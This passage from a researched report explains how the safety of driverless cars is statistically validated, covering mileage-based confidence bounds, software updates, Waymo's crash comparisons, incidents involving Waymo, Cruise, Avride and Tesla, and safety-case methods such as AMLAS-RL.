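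After one failure, an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can return to 95% confidence after enough further correct decisions. An assessor who starts with the same beliefs but knows which type of failure it was may never return to it, because those beliefs limit only the total failure rate and so allow for the possibility that a good monitor never makes that type of error. Keeping less detailed records therefore made the monitor look better than the evidence justified. If the assessor can also justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, a finite number of correct decisions is again enough to restore 95% confidence.

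### When the assumptions fail

The simple bound and the 69-million-mile example both assume a constant failure rate, independent miles, representative roads and unchanged software. None of these assumptions holds fully in real driving.

A failure rate can change with the season or with traffic, so miles driven in summer may be poor evidence of safety in winter. The rate also depends on the roads. Suppose a system causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles on quiet suburban roads and 5 on busy city streets. If 99% of the test miles are suburban, it has about a 50% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. If the operator then splits its driving equally between the two, the rate rises to 2.6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human average. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* therefore requires testers to show that their routes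 cover the relevant hazards well enough, including unknown ones.

Miles aren't independent either, because every car in a fleet usually runs the same policy. One weakness can cause several crashes on the same day, for instance when sudden snow covers a city. If deaths came in clusters of five on average, a system with the human death rate would have a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and the required death-free distance would rise to about 1.4 billion miles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for some dependence by treating the chance of a failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown.

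Developers also change the software during testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new version of the learned part changes the kinds of error the subsystem has to catch.

### Evidence from earlier software

Strictly, a car with a retrained policy is a new system, so its mileage starts again at zero. But no company could finish a test of hundreds of millions of miles if every update reset the count. Counting all the old miles in full would be just as unreasonable, because retraining can introduce new failures.

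Zhao and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million death-free miles from the earlier example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all of those miles carry over and the new version needs no further driving. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own, and at 80%, about 170 million.

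The 170 million is more than the 69 million the old version needed when it had no driving record. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the developer's goal, but the calculation for the new version uses only the comparison between the two. In the worst case, the 20% doubt means that the old version almost never fails while the new one fails slightly more often than is acceptable. The old version's clean record isn't evidence against this possibility, and an extremely long record makes it more likely relative to the others, which raises the new version's requirement.

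Being 99% confident that an update doesn't make the system more dangerous means that no more than about one in 100 comparable updates does. This is a demanding standard for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because two training runs of the same program can produce very different policies. A developer could run the old and new versions through the same scenarios, but a higher average score wouldn't rule out a new, rare weakness. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that such tests need a sounder statistical basis, including rules for when to stop testing and estimates of the remaining risk.

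Another proposal is to extrapolate from past improvement. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and concluded that the models could help a company plan its tests. The 2020 paper argues against using the trend as evidence of safety, because a trend across past versions can't show whether the next version has a new fault.

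Salako and Muhammad also describe confidence bootstrapping, an approach by Bishop and colleagues. The operator starts with a small amount of driving and expands as the safe record grows, instead of trying to prove a very low failure rate before deployment. The 3/*n* bound roughly illustrates how this works. After 10 million miles without a serious failure, the rate is below 3 per 10 million miles with 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of a failure is about 3% in the next 100,000 miles and about 95% in the next 10 million. The operator can therefore justify driving another 100,000 miles, but not another 10 million. The method limits how many people face the risk while it is still uncertain, but those people are still taking part in a test.

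### Splitting the mileage by operating condition

The bound becomes much weaker when an assessor wants a separate result for each place or condition. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* estimates how roughly 116 million of Waymo's driverless miles are divided among four cities. The table shows the 95% bound that each total would support if no failures of some defined kind had occurred. That condition is an assumption and does not describe Waymo's record.

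| Area | Estimated miles | Upper bound on failures per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 116 million | 2.6 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 million | 6.4 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 million | 8.2 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 million | 11.6 |
| Austin | 7.3 million | 41 |

Even with no deaths, none of these totals would be enough to show a death rate as low as the US rate. The problem is far worse for narrower conditions. If 2% of the Austin miles were in rain at night, that would be about 146,000 miles. Even with no crashes in those miles, the bound would be one failure per 49,000 miles, and the data would still be consistent with a crash rate ten times the reported human rate.

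Checking many conditions also makes it more likely that an unsafe system will pass some of them by luck. With 50 conditions, each at 95% confidence, it could pass two or three this way. To be 95% confident in all 50 bounds at once, the assessor would have to use about 6.9/*n* instead of 3/*n* for each condition, where *n* is the mileage in that condition alone.

Evidence from one condition can count toward another if the two are similar enough. Insurers do this with credibility weighting, which averages a group's own record with that of a wider population and gives the group's own record more weight as it grows. Austin's estimate would then depend heavily on data from the other three cities. The calculation by Zhao and colleagues for a new software version also applies to a new city. An operator with 69 million death-free miles in one city and 99% confidence that the next city is no more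 dangerous would need about 19 million more.

Both methods require the assessor to judge which conditions are alike, but a learned policy, such as the one in Tartu that largely ignored give-way lines, may respond differently to roads that look alike to an engineer. If conditions are too rare for the system to drive enough miles in them, the assessor has to rely mainly on accelerated simulation.

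## What have driverless fleets shown so far?

The most detailed public record of driverless travel comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The record covers the whole driving system, including its remote staff, and public crash records rarely show which training method led to an error.

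### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

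The counts follow from the company's published percentages. The intervals are rough calculations from those counts, treating the human rate as exact. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain differences this large.

Waymo's staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. In its summary, Waymo reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes but cautions that this figure rests on a small number of events. An earlier paper, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. The injury estimate has hardly changed since then, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. Waymo's newer data, which no journal has reviewed, mainly make the estimates for serious injuries and individual cities more precise.

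The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. For front-to-rear crashes the numbers are 169 and 88, and this type makes up almost half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars still had. Waymo's summary table doesn't separate crashes where the Waymo hit the car ahead from those where another car hit the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all operators that report to NHTSA, and its results are consistent with the large reductions at intersections. It doesn't use mileage, so it can't confirm the crash rates.

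### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark combines police crash reports with official estimates of the miles people drive. It covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the types of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its taxis drive most. Location matters a great deal because the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

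Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes, using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate and may not fit each city, but the reduction is large even without it. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

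Many of the collisions that fleets must report are trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. The main comparison therefore uses only injuries and airbag deployments, which both kinds of record define similarly.

Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles on both sides.

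The benchmark still doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. If a Waymo stopped in an awkward place and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash would not be counted.

### Objections and replies

A common objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring how its taxis change safety on today's roads. It also cites a study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so newer cars explain little of the difference. There is still no comparison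 with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Another objection is that a driverless taxi is often empty and never has a driver to injure. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the taxi. It also notes that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the taxi, have fallen by the same proportion.

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that Waymo's taxis drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The local benchmark makes the comparison fair on those roads but gives no evidence about others. Hawkins, a journalist at The Verge, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. One serious gap for judging competence is that the totals combine every software and hardware version Waymo has used. The company says, correctly, that splitting the totals by version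 would leave too few miles for reliable statistics. But combining them makes the rate an average over many past systems, weighted towards recent ones, rather than a measurement of the current one.

The data don't yet support a claim about deaths. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Even with no deaths, it would only now be reaching the minimum mileage needed to show that its death rate matches the US average. The three crashes in the top row of the table include any fatal ones, but Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so the count could rise.

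### Stopped school buses

Drivers must wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo turned out of a side street, drove across the front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and then passed the stop arm. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably occurred.

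The Austin school district had already used cameras on its buses to find Waymo robotaxis passing them improperly. By late November it had documented 19 cases, according to an NHTSA official's email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Michigan Public (2025) reported that in one case the car passed while a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to suspend service while children were traveling to and from school, but the district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

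NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed by Waymo in December, attributes the recall to an August 2025 software release that changed how the company's cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, such as buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly identify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

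The cars lacked the competence to keep waiting until the bus had finished. The feature for priority vehicles had existed before without causing this behaviour, so an update broke something that used to work. A simulated bus that kept its stop arm out for a minute would probably have exposed the fault, provided that the test counted leaving early as a failure. The collision avoidance tests that Waymo described in 2022 count only collisions, so a car that drove past the bus without hitting anyone would pass them. The crash rates in the table also count only collisions, so none of these incidents affects them. It is unclear from the recall report whether reinforcement learning had any part in the change.

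#### Whether the fix worked

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

The last of these had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, states that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles. The car could not determine this itself and had no effective check on a wrong answer. Tests of the driving software alone would have missed the assistant's part in the failure.

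In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The later incidents show that the fix did not fully solve the wider problem. They don't show that violations became more frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the later incidents may cover a longer period and a larger fleet. The agency has kept its incident total confidential, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog's summary of the filing. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and the NTSB's preliminary report gives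 no probable cause.

Waymo says that it does better around school buses than human drivers. By January, Austin's school police had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, compared with 24 to Waymo, but they also found that about 98% of people who received one didn't receive a second. Comparing repeat violations puts a fleet at a disadvantage, since the same software drives many cars and meets far more buses than one person does. A fair test would compare violations per encounter. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus and how Waymo assesses the system's "competency" in obeying bus signals.

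### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote in its suspension order that the taxi moved about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before it stopped again.

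In its recall report that November, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which its programmed response was to pull over. The car therefore failed to identify what it had hit or locate the person, and a fallback meant to make the situation safer caused further injury.

A test with a dummy could have shown this if it had continued after the impact. Many simulated searches for failures end a run as soon as a collision happens, so they miss any second mistake the car makes afterwards. An average over the fleet's miles would have been almost useless, because Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles, and its whole fleet had driven only a few million without a driver.

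The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and passenger service on 24 October, both because it judged the vehicles unsafe for public operation and because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown officials video that ended at the initial stop, before the dragging. Cruise disputed this.

### Incidents in 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run between two vehicles into the road, according to the NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). She reported minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's claim that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact,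 and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If the claim is accurate, the car reacted very well, but 17 mph may still have been too fast beside a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for that location. Testers could examine this by varying the approach speed as well as the braking. Waymo's overall injury rate includes the crash but doesn't show whether the cause was a lack of anticipation or a slow reaction.

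On 20 April, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at roughly 40 mph. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026). In May, after videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, the company paused service in six cities. The system either didn't recognise water too deep to cross or didn't respond correctly to it. Floods are an obvious condition to test, but a simulator would have to reproduce how deep water looks to the sensors. The main crash rates leave out incidents without an injury or airbag deployment, even those that might have been dangerous with passengers on board.

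Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other vehicles when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights the previous December. A fleet that stops at dark traffic lights can obstruct a city, and tests of one car at a time would not show the scale of that problem.

Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber, had more basic difficulties. In May, NHTSA began investigating 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin in which its cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow down or hit stationary objects. The agency wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Every car had a safety monitor on board, but only one report mentioned the monitor trying to intervene (Jones, 2026, *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*). In August,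 Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes without yielding (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*). Lane changes and stationary obstacles are among the easiest situations to simulate, and they are common enough that failures should also show up in an average crash rate. Avride says its incident rate has steadily declined.

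Tesla's record is harder to interpret. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* counts 43 robotaxi crash reports in NHTSA's data, with a median speed of 1 mph just before the crash. Its publisher says it wrote the article using AI and then edited it. In one crash, a car carrying a passenger drove over a raised edge in a parking lot, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a kerb. This suggests that the car failed to recognise where the drivable surface ended, which a test on a closed site could have shown.

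Tesla reports no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. Taken at face value, that puts its injury-crash rate below about 1 per million miles with 95% confidence, compared with Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin. But Tesla's taxis keep to slow streets and parking lots, which the benchmark doesn't match, and the total leaves out miles with a safety monitor. 3.11 million miles is also far too few to judge the rate of serious injuries, for which the Austin benchmark is 0.17 per million miles. Tesla withheld as confidential the written descriptions of four crashes of test cars with human drivers, so outsiders can't tell which competence was missing. Two of those crashes caused minor injuries.

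## How is the evidence combined into a decision to deploy?

Crash records, simulated tests and an agent's own forecasts measure different things, so safety engineers can't simply add them up. They usually combine the evidence in a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular object. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts that people can trust. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

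For a robotaxi, the top claim might be that the car, running a named software version, is acceptably safe to carry passengers on certain streets in dry daylight. The developer divides this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. One might be that the car gives way at pedestrian crossings, and another that it can still brake if its main computer fails. Tests of a policy trained by reinforcement learning would help support the claim about crossings but not the one about braking.

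According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), safety cases came into use after industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Whether the law requires a company to submit one depends on the country.

A case can fail even if all its evidence is accurate. For example, showing that a car handles every hazard on a list supports the claim that it is safe only if the list is complete. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want developers to state completeness as a separate claim and support it with its own evidence. This is demanding, since a quarter of the simulated collisions in Waymo's 2022 review were outside the company's list of scenarios.

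They also want evidence that distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is

$$K = \frac{a - b}{a + b}$$

where *a* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *b* is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. *K* is near 0 for weak evidence, near 1 for strong evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a policy fails either once in a million drives, as its developer claims, or once in 10,000. A test of 1,000 drives without a failure has a probability of 99.9% in the first case and 90.5% in the second, so *K* is only about 0.05. With 30,000 failure-free drives, the probabilities are 97% and 5%, and *K* is about 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend rough judgements of these probabilities in most cases, because precise numbers are rarely available.

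### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning. They designed it for supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Each stage of AMLAS-RL produces an argument and the evidence for it.

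1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into terms that developers can train and test for. If the agent controls the whole vehicle, little translation is necessary.
3. **Data management.** A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data as it practises, so the engineers write plans instead of collecting a dataset. The developers plan the training and their internal tests. An independent team writes a separate verification plan, which the developers can't see while they work.
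4. **Learning.** The developers design the reward function, train one or more policies and choose the best one in their internal tests.
5. **Verification.** The independent team tests the chosen policy and looks for situations in which it fails.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the policy in the complete system, test it in realistic scenarios and log its errors.

If a policy fails at any stage, the team goes back to an earlier one.

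Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle, which has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The simulator puts the vehicle, the goal, an obstacle and eight unsafe zones in random positions. The vehicle must reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. These standards would be far too low for a car, but the example is meant to illustrate the method.

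The reward function gives the agent points for getting closer to the goal. It is meant to deduct 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, but a sign error in the printed formula would turn these penalties into rewards.

| | Requirement | Internal tests (1,000 trials) | General verification (500 trials) | Starting near the obstacle (250 trials) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
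| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 in any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

For the last column, the verification team ran 5,000 more trials and used them to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour. The model keeps track of the remaining energy, the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and a label *m* for the state of the journey. The label is 2 after a collision and 3 when the vehicle reaches the goal. A program then calculates whether

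$$P(m = 3) \ge 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(m = 2) \le 0.1$$

The published formulas swap the two labels, so as written, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The results in the table match the formulas with the labels corrected.

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to stage 3.

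### What the vehicle's results establish

The first conclusion is too strong for the data. With 1,000 trials, a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the internal result is consistent with a true rate from 57% to 63%. With 250 trials, the margin is about 6 points, and the result near the obstacle is consistent with a true rate from 51% to 64%. Both ranges include the required 60%, so the tests don't establish either that the vehicle meets the requirement in general or that it fails to meet it near the obstacle.

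The vehicle would have needed about 626 successes in 1,000 trials, instead of 602, to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 60%. If its true rate is 60.2%, it would need about 160,000 trials to have even a 50% chance of showing this. A policy with a true rate of 65% would have an 80% chance of passing with only about 600 trials. Training a better policy may therefore take less work than running more tests on one that barely meets the standard.

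The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the teams checked only the average, which can be under 20 even when some missions exceed it. For example, if the vehicle spent 5 steps in unsafe zones in nine missions out of ten and 114 in the tenth, the average would be 15.9. Near the obstacle the average was above 20, which proves that the vehicle broke the limit in at least one mission. It may also have broken the limit in the general tests, and the teams could have shown whether it did by reporting the share of missions over the limit.

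The collision results are clearer. The top of their margin of error is below 10% in general verification and slightly above 10% near the obstacle.

Separate verification matters because the developers may choose among several policies. A policy with a true success rate of 58% has about an 11% chance of scoring 60% or more in 1,000 trials. If the developers test ten such policies and keep the best, the chance that it scores at least 60% rises to about 67%. A fresh test of the chosen policy by another team removes this advantage from selection.

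### Agents that keep learning or take instructions

AMLAS-RL tests a policy after its training has finished. An earlier proposal by Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, deals with an agent that continues to learn in use. Its safety case rests on four claims:

- The system is in a safe configuration now.
- When it changes its behaviour in response to a reward or a penalty, the new behaviour adds no new hazard.
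- If it can't change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The second claim is very hard to support, because each change produces a policy nobody has tested. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for all four claims to later work. They also warn that strict limits on learning could stop an agent from discovering the safest behaviour. A car company can avoid most of this difficulty by freezing the policy before release and assessing every update as a new version, but it still has to support the last two claims. Cruise's taxi further injured a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer.

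Cars that take spoken or typed instructions add another hazard, because a passenger may ask for something dangerous, such as reversing into traffic. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) offer two reusable argument templates for cars driven by vision-language-action models. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

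The templates divide each claim by what the car is doing, such as overtaking, reversing or crossing an intersection. This is useful because the same instruction can be safe on an empty road and dangerous at a junction. The researchers applied the templates to SimLingo, a research system that drives in the CARLA simulator. The exercise shows how to organise the argument, but not how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction. The templates work the same way whether or not developers trained the model with reinforcement learning.

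### Waymo's readiness reviews

Waymo has published more about its approval process than most developers. Waymo (2020) explained that each approval decision covers one configuration of the driving system, in one operational design domain, for one use and one vehicle model. For example, approval for residential streets with a 25 mph limit may need a different analysis from approval for a mix of faster roads.

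Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, set out the company's approach to safety cases. Two years later, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, listed the twelve criteria that Waymo checks before each release. Six are mainly about driving:

- avoiding collisions that other road users start, compared with the model of an attentive driver
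- the predicted collision rate, compared with human drivers
- obeying traffic rules
- behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- situations with a high potential for injury
- unnecessary stops and delays

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of engineering requirements, software bugs, unresolved risks and monitoring after release. All twelve apply to the complete driving system and its operation, whatever technology it uses. A company could meet them without separately measuring the competence of a learned policy.

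At Waymo, the people responsible for each test method report their results to a committee of senior leaders, which recommends a decision to the company's Safety Board. Waymo sets its targets before each review but doesn't publish them. It has no formula for combining the criteria, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked deployments.

The board can also attach conditions to its approval, such as excluding some weather conditions, releasing the software to the fleet gradually, capping the total mileage and specifying how to divide it among cities. A mileage cap limits the harm from a mistaken approval. If the true failure rate were one per million miles, a fleet capped at 100,000 miles would have an expected 0.1 failures before the next review.

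Outsiders can therefore see which questions Waymo asks, but not the pass marks or the results. Using judgement allows people to consider evidence that is hard to express as a number, but it also makes it easier for them to excuse a poor result in one area because of a good result in another. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness.

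The process also missed at least one serious fault. An August 2025 software release, a few months after the paper appeared, led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. One of the twelve criteria already covered compliance with traffic rules, including success rates per encounter for the behaviours Waymo considers most important, but it doesn't name those behaviours.

### The problem of confirmation bias

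A safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe, and the people who write it often work for a company that wants to deploy the system. They may look for evidence that supports the claim and give too little weight to other evidence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, accept that this criticism is credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

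The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites the inquiry as evidence that safety cases contributed to the accident by encouraging paperwork over safety. Hawkins quotes the inquiry's finding that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. These readings are compatible, because a bad safety case can give false reassurance about a danger that a good one would expose.

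The delivery vehicle is a milder case of the problem. Imrie and colleagues took 60.2% as a sign that the vehicle met the 60% requirement, although a policy that falls short could easily produce the same result. But their verification team also tested the vehicle near the obstacle, where it was most likely to have trouble, and this kind of search counteracts the bias.

Most proposed remedies require a search for problems. In Hawkins's method, the people writing the safety argument stop after each step and look for reasons it might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. A defeater may contradict the claim directly, as when a car has already had a kind of crash that the claim rules out. It may also show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, as when the tests used an older version of the software. Bloomfield and Rushby add a countercase, which is a complete argument that the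 system is unsafe.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each defeater, so that reviewers can follow what happened to it. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

Independent reviewers can also help. At Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop the test methods lead the team that writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks the case for bias. But this reviewer is also internal, so the arrangement is weaker than an outside review.

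There is little evidence of how well any of this works. Habli and colleagues point out that the effectiveness of safety activities in general is also in question. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of putting a number on confidence in the whole argument would give trustworthy results in practice. A statement that a safety case is "97% certain" therefore deserves much less trust than a 95% bound on a failure rate, which comes from a count and stated assumptions.

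### A decision for each operating condition

Fixing the decision rule before seeing the results helps guard against bias. Suppose an operator and an assessor agree that a car may have no more than one serious failure per million kilometres, with 95% confidence in each operating condition. If the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below that limit, the operator may deploy the car in that condition. If the lower bound is above the limit, the car is unfit for that condition. Otherwise, its safety there is unproven. The figures below are invented, and the operator treats tunnels as a separate condition regardless of time or weather.

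| Condition | Distance | Failures | 95% bound per million km | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 6 million km | 0 | At most 0.5 | Permitted |
| Night rain | 1 million km | 0 | At most 3 | Unproven |
| Tunnels | 4 million km | 12 | At least 1.7 | Unfit |

With no failures, the upper bound is three divided by the distance. The lower bound for tunnels is the failure rate at which the car would have a 5% chance of failing 12 or more times in 4 million km. If all three bounds had to hold at once with 95% confidence, they would be about 0.7, 4.1 and 1.5, and the verdicts would stay the same.

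The car averages about 1.1 failures per million km over all 11 million km, so an operator who looked only at that average would have no grounds to deploy it, even in dry daylight.

#### Dry daylight

The permission covers only the conditions that the 6 million km represent. A competence profile compares the agent's internal scores across situations, using methods such as interestingness analysis, and can show which conditions need closer study. For example, it might show that familiarity drops when the sun is low. If the car has driven 300,000 km in low sun without a failure, the bound for those conditions is 10 failures per million km. The operator should then treat low sun as unproven and keep the car off the road around sunrise and sunset.

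Stress tests could reverse the decision. Suppose a simulation, correctly weighted for how often each situation happens on the road, estimates 2 failures per million km in daylight. At that rate, the chance of driving 6 million km without a failure is less than one in 100,000. Either the simulator is wrong or the test drives missed a dangerous situation that passengers will meet. The operator should suspend the permission until it knows which.

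Road failures could also reverse the verdict. With one failure in the 6 million km, the upper bound would be about 0.8, and the car would still pass. With two, the bound would be about 1.05, and the verdict would change to unproven. A retrained policy would need a new decision, although the assessor might give it some credit for the old policy's record.

Self-assessment adds little to the bound, but if the car predicts that it will drive poorly, that is still a reason to cancel a trip, even in good weather. The car must also recognise when it is leaving the permitted conditions, since a dry trip can end in rain. The safety case needs a separate claim that the car can detect rain or darkness and stop safely.

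#### Night rain

If nothing else is known, the car needs another 2 million km of night rain without a failure. An operator that wants to allow for one failure would have to plan from the start for a total of about 4.7 million km. Until then, the car could drive in night rain with a safety driver on board, and the operator would have to count the failures the driver prevented as well as those that happened.

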